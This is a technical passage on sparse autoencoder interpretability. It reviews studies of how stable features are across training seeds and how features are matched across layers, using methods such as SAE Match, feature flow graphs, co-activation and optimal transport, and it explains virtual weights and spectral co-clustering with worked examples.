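Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. If every activation is a sum of exactly k features, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, and the encoder recovers the right features, then enough varied data determines the dictionary up to order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and the theorem assumes an unattainable amount of data, more than 10³⁶⁰ examples for 16,384 features with 64 active. In a toy problem with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK recovered the true features much better than a standard SAE (0.97 against 0.63). On real activations, however, the evidence so far suggests that ReLU SAEs are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

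### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

When a feature from one dictionary doesn't reappear in a second, the second may not cover that part of activation space, or it may represent the same part with different directions. Suppose one run learns the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors and span the same three-dimensional space. But no cosine between the sets exceeds 0.67, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.7.

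In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) present evidence that much of the disagreement between seeds is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The 52% figure looks better than 42% partly because the test ignores encoder directions.

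With about 60 features active per token, only 0.3% of a ReLU SAE's features were unstable, though it explained only 83% of the variance in activations, compared with 89% for TopK. More training made the TopK SAEs more stable, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable features mostly tracked spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Unstable features also had little individual effect. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for this difference by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction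 and to GPT-2's predictions.

To test whether the unstable features occupy the same subspace in every run, the team found the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features and measured how well these directions captured the unstable features of another SAE. The first SAE's directions captured them almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run also worked about as well in other runs.

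The subspace isn't small, though. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, and it was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and about 80% for stable ones. Part of that gap could come from there being fewer unstable features, since a smaller random sample also has a lower effective rank. Sample size is less likely to explain the classifier result.

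In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to cause instability, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

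Checking whether features reappear across dictionaries also tests whether they reflect structure the model learned. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the automatic explanations of many features still scored well.

### Agreement without similarity

Paulo and Belrose's criterion has two parts: the encoder and decoder matchings must agree, and the cosines must be high. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how far apart these can be. They prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features, and that the encoder and decoder matchings then agree, under four conditions:

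1. Both runs minimise the same loss.
2. Both have enough data for the measured loss to approach its true average.
3. Training reaches the minimum.
4. That minimum is unique, apart from the order of the features.

The experiments with different seeds cast doubt on the last two. If training stops at different local minima, or if several dictionaries are equally good, more data won't necessarily make the dictionaries from different runs more similar.

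Even when the matchings agree, the features may not be alike. The Hungarian algorithm picks the best available partner, however poor. If a feature has a cosine of 0.45 with one candidate and 0.05 with all the others, in both encoder and decoder, both matchings will probably choose that candidate. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

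| SAE type | Training tokens | Both matchings agree | They agree and both cosines reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. At 5 million tokens, the decoder vectors of its matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.45. That is more than 20 standard deviations above chance in 2,304 dimensions, so the matched features are clearly related, but they may not share a meaning. In one ReLU pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature fired on medical words and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

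Shared initial weights may explain some of this agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both features have the same index number, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If the runs started from the same weights, two features could resemble each other because neither had changed much during training, even if they had come to respond to different things. Agreement between the matchings is therefore weak evidence unless the seeds differ.

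The functional scores converged much earlier than the features. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token reference, so good reconstruction doesn't mean the individual features are reproducible.

### Removing a feature and its match

Matching by direction leaves open whether two features do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Li paired features by decoder direction with the Hungarian algorithm, removed a feature from the activations and recorded the change δ in the model's final output. Li then did the same with its match from another seed's SAE, which gave a change δ′. The error is

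ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

| Model and layer | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs that pass among those with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 70% | 89% |

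No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or below passed in these three settings either. The usual cutoff therefore rules out bad matches, but up to two-fifths of the pairs above it still fail.

A short calculation shows why. Before the later layers run, the error between what the two features add to the activations is

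1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across all image patches, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Even if the features fire in perfect proportion (ρ = 1) and r takes its best possible value, the error is 1 − c². A decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore gives an error of at least 0.51, and reducing the error to 0.25 requires a cosine of about 0.87.

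This error takes less compute than the full test and predicted its result well. Its predictions were wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on encoder and decoder cosines alone was wrong for 57 to 86. The best decoder cutoff for the cosine rule was 0.96, so 0.7 is too lenient for replacing a feature with its match in an experiment.

Li also tried to rebuild each feature's contribution from a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary, but this worked for hardly any of the pairs with low cosines. Two dictionaries can apparently cover the same subspace even if one can't reproduce the other's individual features, perhaps because their features fire on different inputs. The experiment used vision models and SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

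### Dictionaries of different widths

When one dictionary is larger than the other, a one-to-one matching pairs every feature of the smaller one and leaves the larger one's remaining features unmatched. If the dictionaries have 16,384 and 65,536 features, at most a quarter of the larger one's features can be matched, even if both dictionaries represent exactly the same concepts.

Feature splitting makes this worse. In the earlier example, a general feature had a cosine of 0.89 with each of its specialised variants. A one-to-one matching would pair the general feature with one variant and treat the others as new or give them unrelated partners. Nearest-neighbour matching from the larger dictionary to the smaller one is more informative here because it matches every variant to the general feature. Running it in the other direction as well shows whether each of the smaller dictionary's features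 still appears in some form in the larger one.

The score can also leave out unmatched features without showing that it has. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80 true features. The average matched cosine was 0.95 between an SAE and the true features but only 0.77 between two SAEs. They attribute the gap to spare capacity, since several learned features can fit the same true feature and each run may learn different ones. But the first score averages over only 80 matched pairs, while the second also includes the surplus features, so some gap would be likely anyway. When the SAEs had 80 features and the data had 800 true ones, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60.

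### Checking maps and clusters with a second run

Anyone who makes a claim about a map or cluster should train a second SAE with another seed and repeat the analysis. Comparing separately fitted maps by eye is not enough. A better check is to match features between the two dictionaries, take a feature's ten nearest neighbours in the first, and count how many of their counterparts are near that feature's own counterpart in the second. If 42% of features have counterparts and the feature's neighbours are typical in this respect, only about four of the ten can be counted, because the rest have no counterpart.

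A cluster of features can span a similar subspace in both dictionaries even if the individual features don't match. To test this for a group such as the days of the week, one can find the subspace that the group spans in the first dictionary, run the same search in the second, and measure how much of the second group lies in the first group's subspace. Random groups of the same size from the second dictionary provide the baseline. If the subspaces match but the features don't, the model's activations probably have structure in that subspace, but the number of features and the boundaries between them come from the training run.

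Researchers with several training runs can also map only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. A map of a single dictionary could instead colour each dot by how often its feature reappears across runs, to show which regions depend on the seed.

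## Matching features across layers and modules

Matching features between layers is harder than matching them between training runs, because the activations change from one layer to the next. When a feature has no match, the model may have altered it, or the two dictionaries may differ, as they do even when trained on the same activations. Researchers have tried to match features by comparing the SAEs' weights, the tokens on which features fire, and the model's internal states at those tokens.

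### Shared coordinates and drift

Vectors written to the residual stream stay there unless something cancels them, so a concept can keep its direction for several layers. Taking the cosine between decoder directions from neighbouring layers therefore makes sense.

The scale changes, however, because the residual stream tends to grow longer as layers add to it, and each block normalises the stream before reading it. If the stream's length grows from 100 to 300, a contribution of length 10 shrinks from 10% of the total to about 3%, so the model has to write the feature again to keep it at 10%. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) observed in *Mechanistic Permutability* that the average JumpReLU threshold in the Gemma Scope dictionaries rises with the length of the stream.

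What features represent also changes across layers. Features in early layers often respond to properties of words, such as their first letters, while those in later layers tend to be more abstract. The features that best match a given direction may therefore have different meanings at distant layers.

Other hook points are harder to compare. The output of an MLP has the same coordinates as the residual stream, but it contains only what one layer adds. Once the MLP at layer 12 has added a concept to the stream, the concept doesn't have to be added again at layer 13. Two neighbouring MLP dictionaries can therefore have little in common even if the stream hardly changes.

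Gemma Scope's attention SAEs can't be compared directly with the other dictionaries, because their vectors have 2,048 entries instead of 2,304. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own attention SAEs on the attention output just before it joins the residual stream.

### SAE Match and folding

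SAE Match, a method from Balagansky and colleagues, assumes that a later layer's dictionary contains mostly the same features as an earlier layer's, in a different order. Without using any text, it looks for the one-to-one matching that minimises the total squared distance between the weights of matched features.

Before comparing the weights, SAE Match "folds" each feature's threshold θᵢ into them. For a feature with encoder direction wᵢ, encoder offset bᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the new values are

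wᵢ′ = wᵢ / θᵢ

bᵢ′ = bᵢ / θᵢ

dᵢ′ = θᵢ dᵢ

θᵢ′ = 1

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4 and a decoder vector d, and the encoder returns 6. Before folding, the feature adds 6d. After folding, the encoder returns 1.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the feature adds 1.5 × 4d = 6d. Because the new threshold is 1, the folded decoder vector is the smallest contribution the feature can make when it fires.

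Folding can, however, change which vectors are close together. The table compares two candidates with a feature whose decoder direction has length 1 and whose threshold is 1:

| Candidate | Cosine with the feature | Threshold | Squared distance before folding | Squared distance after folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.10 | 9.40 |
| B2 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

After folding, the squared distance to B1 is 1² + 4² − 2 × 4 × 0.95 = 9.4. B1 points in almost the same direction as the feature, but B2 is now much closer, so a difference in scale can outweigh a difference in angle.

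That is how nearest-neighbour matching would work, but a one-to-one matching has to use B1 somewhere. Every possible matching includes the same vectors, so their squared lengths always add up to the same total. The matching with the smallest squared distance is therefore the one that maximises

Σᵢ θᵢ θ′π(i) cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))

where π(i) is the later feature matched to feature i. This is the total cosine from the previous section, with each pair weighted by the product of its thresholds. Call the feature in the table A1, and suppose the earlier layer has one other feature, A2, with a threshold of 3 and cosines of 0.50 with B1 and 0.30 with B2:

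| Matching | Total cosine | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with B1, A2 with B2 | 1.25 | 4.88 |
| A1 with B2, A2 with B1 | 1.20 | 6.84 |

Folding reverses the choice because A2 and B1 both have high thresholds, so their cosine counts for more than A1's.

Balagansky and colleagues introduced folding to account for the growth of the residual stream. When only decoder vectors are compared, folding can affect the best matching only through differences between thresholds within a layer. If every threshold in the later layer doubled, every weighted cosine would double too, and the best matching would stay the same. In the full method, which also compares encoder vectors and offsets, overall growth affects the matching only by giving the decoder more weight relative to the encoder.

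### How well SAE Match works on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match mainly on Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features, one for the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. A language model compared the published explanations of matched features and rated each pair's meanings as the same, possibly the same, or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 ratings, from 100 chains of matched features across 16 layers.

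Folding improved these ratings and raised the matching score, which measures how often two matched features are active together. Unfolded matching also had a higher squared error on folded weights, but this is weaker evidence because folded matching minimises that error.

The team also tried matching features between layers 19 and 20 using only part of the weights. Decoder vectors alone gave about as good a matching score as encoder and decoder vectors together, while encoder vectors alone did poorly. One likely reason is that an encoder direction also depends on which other features at its layer could falsely activate it, so it can change even when the concept's direction does not.

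Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number that did began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to uneven sparsity. The average number of active features per token was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4, and matched features predicted the next layer's activations better when dictionaries were chosen for more even sparsity. But the average stayed between 68 and 77 from layers 5 to 10, so uneven sparsity can't explain the poor matches there.

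Bad explanations may be part of the problem. The matching score also fell in the early layers, but not to zero, so some matched features fired together even though their explanations differed. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe.

Matches from layers 10, 12 and 20 to later layers worsened gradually, but the matched features stayed substantially similar for about five layers. One can match distant layers directly or by chaining the matchings between neighbouring layers. Errors build up in a chain. If each step is right for 80% of features and the errors are independent, only about 33% of chains are still correct after five steps. In the experiments, chained matchings worked reasonably well for nearby layers but diverged from direct matchings for layers further apart.

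Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, rearranged the feature activations according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But encoding and decoding the earlier activation with its own SAE, without any matching, worked at least as well. The skipped layer may have changed the residual stream so little that almost any sensible reconstruction would have worked, so the result is weak evidence that the matches are correct.

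### Feature flow graphs

SAE Match compares only the residual stream at different layers, so it can't show which module produced a new feature. Laptev and colleagues compare each residual-stream feature's decoder direction with three other dictionaries: the previous layer's residual stream, and the same layer's MLP and attention outputs. In each one they find the highest cosine, which gives three scores, s(R) for the residual stream, s(M) for the MLP and s(A) for attention. They interpret the scores as follows:

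| s(R) | s(M) or s(A) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Transformed by the MLP or attention |
| Low | At least one high | Newly made by the MLP or attention |
| Low | Both low | Not explained by cosine similarity |

What counts as high differs from layer to layer. Repeating the comparison backwards through the model gives a flow graph, which links a feature to its closest predecessors at every earlier layer. Unlike SAE Match, this method lets several later features share one predecessor.

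One graph starts from a feature for particle physics at layer 24. At layer 7, the chain reaches a feature whose cosine is 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements but only 0.3 with its closest predecessor in the residual stream, a feature for dark matter. By the rules in the table, the MLP at layer 7 created this feature. The graph still continues back to the first layers, because some feature always has the highest cosine. The earlier part may show related topics, but there is little reason to think it shows where the particle physics feature came from. (When Laptev and colleagues used graphs for steering, they cut them wherever s(R) fell below 0.5.)

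Searching for the highest cosine similarity also misses deletions. A module erases a feature by adding a vector in the opposite direction, which has a cosine similarity near −1 and so ranks last in the search.

To check the scores against real text, the team took five tokens from each of 1,000 passages, split evenly among web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code. They grouped the active features by which of their three closest predecessors were active on the same token. The scores generally differed between groups as expected. For example, features with an active MLP predecessor but no active residual-stream one tended to have a high s(M) and a low s(R).

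The largest group, however, was "from nowhere", meaning features with no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic firing or matching errors may be the cause. A feature's group also depended on context. Of the features whose only active predecessor on some token was in the residual stream, 72% were "from nowhere" on another token. It is therefore safer to describe where a feature usually comes from than to assign it a single origin.

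In Gemma's later layers, more features came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise in features from the residual stream alone, so later layers may create fewer new features. Features with attention predecessors were rare in Gemma but much more common in Llama. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention SAEs were poorly trained, which would affect the results because a flow graph can only include features that the SAEs have learned.

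They then tested whether removing a predecessor switches off the later feature. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the layer. Removing the closest predecessor was much more effective than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the ranking contains causal information. When a feature had several active predecessors, they usually had to remove all of them to switch the feature off. Even then, the feature often stayed active, so the graph had missed some of its causes.

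The direct effect of removing a predecessor on a later feature depends on the virtual weight between the two features. The cosine similarity between their decoder directions can serve as a proxy for that weight when the later feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar.

To steer generated text, Laptev and colleagues started with ten features related to scientific concepts and used their flow graphs to find related features at other layers. Suppressing features across several layers kept scientific topics out of the text better than suppressing only the original ten. Steering several layers to add a topic usually made the topic stronger but could also make the text less coherent. Successful steering doesn't prove that the graphs' links are correct, since any set of features on the same topic might help.

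### Features that fire together in adjacent layers

A different approach ignores the vectors and compares when features fire. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer. Each of the 12 dictionaries had 24,576 features, so there were more than six billion pairs. They used four measures:

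- the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations
- Jaccard similarity
- necessity, the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires
- sufficiency, the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later one also fires

For every measure except the Pearson correlation, they counted a feature as firing only if it reached 20% of its maximum activation.

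They called a feature "passed through" if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. They chose this cutoff by reading pairs of explanations and judging whether the meanings were the same. One chain of features about panic ran from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 from each layer to the next.

By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the next, and in the later layers the share rose to 80%. Some features probably went unmatched because separately trained SAEs learn different dictionaries, not because the model's representations changed between layers. Training a second SAE on the *same* layer and applying the same cutoff would show how many features go unmatched for this reason alone.

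Balcells and colleagues also considered whether the next layer still contained the vanished feature but its SAE had failed to capture it. In that case, the SAE's error, the part of the activation missing from its reconstruction, should point partly in the vanished feature's direction. They found no sign of this and concluded that the features probably no longer existed, perhaps because they had split or merged. But this doesn't prove that the model had discarded the information, because the next SAE could have reconstructed the same direction with a combination of other features, leaving no trace of it in the error.

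Some features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. When either of two layer 0 features for names containing "Life" fired, the same layer 1 feature for "Life" almost always fired too, which resembles an OR gate.

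An AND gate requires more than high necessity. Suppose an earlier feature for the Baltic region fires on 1,000 tokens, an earlier Estonia feature fires on 100 of those, and a later Estonia feature fires on the same 100. Both earlier features have a necessity of 1, but the later one is a copy of the earlier Estonia feature. For an AND gate, the later feature must also fire whenever both earlier ones do, and neither earlier feature can be enough by itself. Similarly, for an OR gate, the later feature must rarely fire when neither earlier one does.

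The team also grouped the features into communities that spanned several layers. Some communities were chains of near-copies, but in others the features became more specialised. For example, a layer 2 feature fired on "evidence" in discussions of law, economics and science, while a related feature at layer 4 fired mainly on evidence in court.

Links between layers can also expose bad explanations. One GPT-2 feature had a correlation of 0.99 with its successor, but its automatic explanation mentioned padding or cushioning, although the feature fired on the words "pad" and "pads". Errors like this could make correct matches look wrong in any test that relies on explanations, including the one used for SAE Match.

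Correlated features may have a common cause without affecting each other. Balcells and colleagues looked for direct effects by removing earlier features one at a time and measuring the change in later ones. For all four measures, higher-scoring pairs had larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity. Removing one feature at a time can miss causes, because when either of two features is enough to trigger a third, removing just one has no effect.

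Rare features also make matching difficult. Between layers 4 and 5, about 86% of feature pairs fired together on ten or fewer of 10 million tokens. Increasing the sample to 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average, but most correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence that the strong correlations, which are the ones that matter, are stable.

Balcells and colleagues briefly tried matching features by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, but dropped it because early results were unpromising. They give two possible reasons: the residual stream may gradually reorganise its directions, and cosine similarity does not depend on the text passing through the model.

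### Semantic optimal transport

Two features can respond to the same concept without firing on the same tokens, as with the earlier "Monday" features for news and fiction. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) handles such cases by comparing the model's internal states at the tokens where each feature fires.

The method takes the 500 tokens that activate each feature most strongly and weights them by activation. To compare a feature from layer 12 with one from layer 13, it looks up the model's activation vectors at layer 13 for both features' tokens. Each feature then becomes a weighted cloud of points in the same space. Because the weights in each cloud add up to 1, doubling all of a feature's activations doesn't change its cloud, so folding is unnecessary.

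The distance between two clouds is the Wasserstein distance, the least total effort needed to turn one cloud into the other. If πₚᵩ is the amount of weight moved from point zₚ to point zᵩ, the distance is

W = min Σₚᵩ πₚᵩ ‖zₚ − zᵩ‖

where the minimum covers every way of moving all the weight from the first cloud to the second.

Suppose three features each fire equally strongly on two tokens, whose states lie on a line. Feature A's states are at 0 and 10, feature B's are at 1 and 11, and feature C's are both at 5. Comparing averages would match A with C, since both average 5. The Wasserstein distance is smaller between A and B, at 1, than between A and C, at 5, because each of A's points has to move only 1 unit to reach one of B's. To save time, Cao and colleagues calculate the Wasserstein distance only for the 25 candidates with the closest averages, so the method could still miss a match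 like B if enough other features have closer averages.

They tested the method on the residual stream of GPT-2 and the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of layers, they matched 100 features, and a language model wrote descriptions of both features in each match and judged whether they were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar:

| Layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Folded decoder distance |
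|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, residual stream, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma, MLP output, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma, MLP output, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma, MLP output, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

For neighbouring layers of GPT-2's residual stream, the two-point lead over decoder cosine is weak evidence of a real difference. The reported error margins of about two points cover only variation between repeated judgements of the same matches. A result near 68% on a sample of 100 features has a standard error of nearly five points, although using the same features for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Decoder cosine is much faster to compute and seems to work about as well here.

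The 38-point lead on Gemma's neighbouring MLP outputs is far too large to be due to chance. It would make sense if MLPs at neighbouring layers respond to similar contexts but write different vectors. In that case, both measures would be correct, because decoder cosine compares what the features write and optimal transport compares what they respond to.

The evaluation favours optimal transport, because the judge's descriptions were also based on the tokens that activate each feature. Cao and colleagues ran a second test that depends less on descriptions. They replaced the original feature with its match and measured the model's prediction loss. On Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was 2.74784 with optimal transport and 2.74774 with decoder cosine. These losses are nearly identical, so there is little evidence that the features matched by optimal transport do the same job in the model.

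The folded-distance results also need careful interpretation. Cao and colleagues present this method as SAE Match, but their description suggests that it picks the candidate with the closest folded vector, without a one-to-one matching. Differences in threshold can then outweigh differences in direction, as they did for candidates B1 and B2. This could help explain why the folded distance did ten points worse than decoder cosine between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2. Those dictionaries have no JumpReLU thresholds, so the team used each feature's smallest observed activation instead, and that value may be noisy.

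Chaining matches between neighbouring layers reduced accuracy in GPT-2. Matching by decoder cosine from layer 5 to layer 11 found similar features 20.0% of the time when done directly and 7.8% when chained. On Gemma's MLP outputs, chaining made little difference, probably because the decoder-based matches were already poor.

The method also distinguished between features with similar topics but different functions. In Gemma's layer 19 MLP, Cao and colleagues recorded which sums of two single-digit numbers activated each feature. For example, a feature might fire whenever the first number was 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match preferred the matches found by optimal transport. They also judged similarity by when features fired, so the experiment doesn't test whether the features had similar effects.

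### Splitting, merging, appearing and vanishing

The convenient assumption that each feature has exactly one counterpart can't hold throughout a model whose layers compute anything new. If 20% of the features in one layer vanish and an equal number of new ones appear in the next, at least 20% of the pairs in a one-to-one matching are wrong. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one and suggest trying more flexible methods in future work.

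As with dictionaries of different widths, matching each feature to its nearest neighbour solves some of these problems, depending on the direction of the search:

| Change between layers | One-to-one matching | Closest earlier feature for each later one | Closest later feature for each earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature splits | Links one of the new features to the original | Can link all the new features to the original | Links the original to one of the new features |
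| Several features merge | Links one original to the merged feature | Links the merged feature to one original | Can link all the originals to the merged feature |
| A new feature appears | Gives it a false match | Gives it a false match unless there is a cutoff | Can leave it unmatched |
| A feature vanishes | Gives it a false match | Can leave it unmatched | Gives it a false match unless there is a cutoff |

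Laptev and colleagues search backwards, matching each feature to its closest predecessor, because they want to know where features come from. This works well for splits, such as the general "evidence" feature that led to a more specialised one, but less well for merges, because it keeps only one of the two "Life" features behind the combined one. Searching in both directions would find more of these relationships, and features with no close match in either direction may have appeared or vanished.

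It isn't clear how common these changes are at different depths. In GPT-2, the share of features without a highly correlated counterpart rose in the later layers. In Gemma, the quality of SAE Match's pairs improved after layer 10, and flow graphs suggested that fewer new features appear in later layers. The models may really differ. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and Gemma 2 2B has 26, so each GPT-2 layer may do a larger share of the computation. But requiring a correlation of 0.95 is also a much stricter test than requiring similar explanations, and the low ratings in Gemma's early layers may partly reflect bad explanations. Applying both tests to the same dictionaries would help separate these causes.

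Another option is to build the links during training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) first trains features at the last layer to predict the model's output, then works backwards, selecting features at each earlier layer that predict those of the next. One feature can help predict several others, and several can help predict one. But because the features are trained for prediction instead of reconstruction, they may leave out parts of an activation that have little effect on the output. Crosscoders also avoid a separate matching step, by learning one shared dictionary for several layers.

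## Linking decoder directions to the encoder directions that read them

Comparing decoder directions shows whether two features are alike, but not whether one affects the other. Virtual weights are a better indication of that, because they compare the decoder direction an earlier feature writes with the encoder direction a later feature reads.

### The matrix of virtual weights

Let dᵢ be the decoder vector of feature i in an earlier dictionary and wⱼ the encoder vector of feature j in a later one. The virtual weight from i to j is their dot product, and one matrix holds the virtual weights of all pairs:

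M = W_enc(later) W_dec(earlier), so that Mⱼᵢ = wⱼ · dᵢ

Each row of M belongs to a later feature and each column to an earlier one. For two SAEs on the residual stream, the number that decides whether feature j fires is

wⱼ · x + bⱼ = Σᵢ fᵢMⱼᵢ + wⱼ · (b_dec + e + Δ) + bⱼ

Here x is the activation at the later hook point, fᵢ is how strongly earlier feature i fires, and b_dec and bⱼ are the offsets of the earlier decoder and the later encoder. The vector e is what the earlier SAE fails to reconstruct, and Δ is everything the attention and MLP blocks add between the two hook points. Virtual weights account only for the sum over i.

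Suppose two earlier features have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so a map of decoder directions shows them as unrelated. A later feature with the encoder direction (1, 1)/√2 has a dot product of 0.71 with each. If it fires only when its input exceeds 1, neither earlier feature can activate it alone at strength 1, but both together can, because their contributions sum to 1.41.

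Conversely, the virtual weight can be zero even when two features have similar decoder directions. The encoder (1, −0.75) from the first section belongs to a feature whose decoder direction is (1, 0). An earlier feature with decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, but the virtual weight between the two features is exactly 0.

The cosine between two features' decoder directions can approximate the virtual weight between them only when the later feature's encoder and decoder directions are similar. In an SAE trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder directions, with lower values for features that have close neighbours. The approximation is therefore probably worst in the most crowded parts of a dictionary.

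A large virtual weight between two residual-stream SAEs often means only that a concept is still in the stream one layer later. It also doesn't prove that the language model uses the direction, because an SAE's encoder isn't part of the model. Transcoders come closer to proving this. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes them as approximating an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder feature's encoder vector reads what the MLP receives, and its decoder vector contributes to what the MLP writes. Much of the evidence on virtual weights comes from transcoders for this reason.

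### Drawing writers and readers on one map

We can treat M as a bipartite graph, with earlier features on one side, later features on the other, and links only between the sides. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) explains that a group in such a graph is a set of nodes that connect to the same nodes. Two earlier features therefore belong to the same group if the same later features read them, even though they are not linked to each other.

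Spectral co-clustering, a method for grouping documents and words at the same time, can place both sides on one map. With features instead of documents and words, the steps are:

1. Set the negative entries of M to zero and keep only the strongest positive ones. Call the result A.
2. Add up each feature's links, giving a total rⱼ for each later feature and cᵢ for each earlier one.
3. Divide each link by the square root of the two totals: Âⱼᵢ = Aⱼᵢ / √(rⱼcᵢ).
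4. Compute the leading singular vectors of Â. They come in pairs, with a vector u that has one entry for each later feature and a vector v that has one for each earlier feature. Discard the first pair, which reflects only the totals.
5. Use the next two pairs as the axes of the map. On each axis, later feature j goes at uⱼ/√rⱼ and earlier feature i at vᵢ/√cᵢ.

Zha, He and colleagues (2001), in *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering*, derive the method from the problem of cutting the graph in two. They look for the cut that removes the least link weight relative to the total weight on each side. If they didn't divide by these totals, the best cut would often separate only a few weakly linked nodes from the rest. *Randomized SVD Approximations for Spectral Co-Clustering of Word-Document Matrices* (2026) notes that finding the best cut exactly is NP-complete, so the method lets each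 node take any position on a line instead of assigning it to one half. Zha and colleagues also show that correspondence analysis, a statistical method for tables of counts, leads to the same singular vectors.

The positions have a simple interpretation. If xⱼ and yᵢ are the positions of the later and earlier features on one axis, and σ is that axis's singular value, then

σxⱼ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢyᵢ / rⱼ

σyᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢxⱼ / cᵢ

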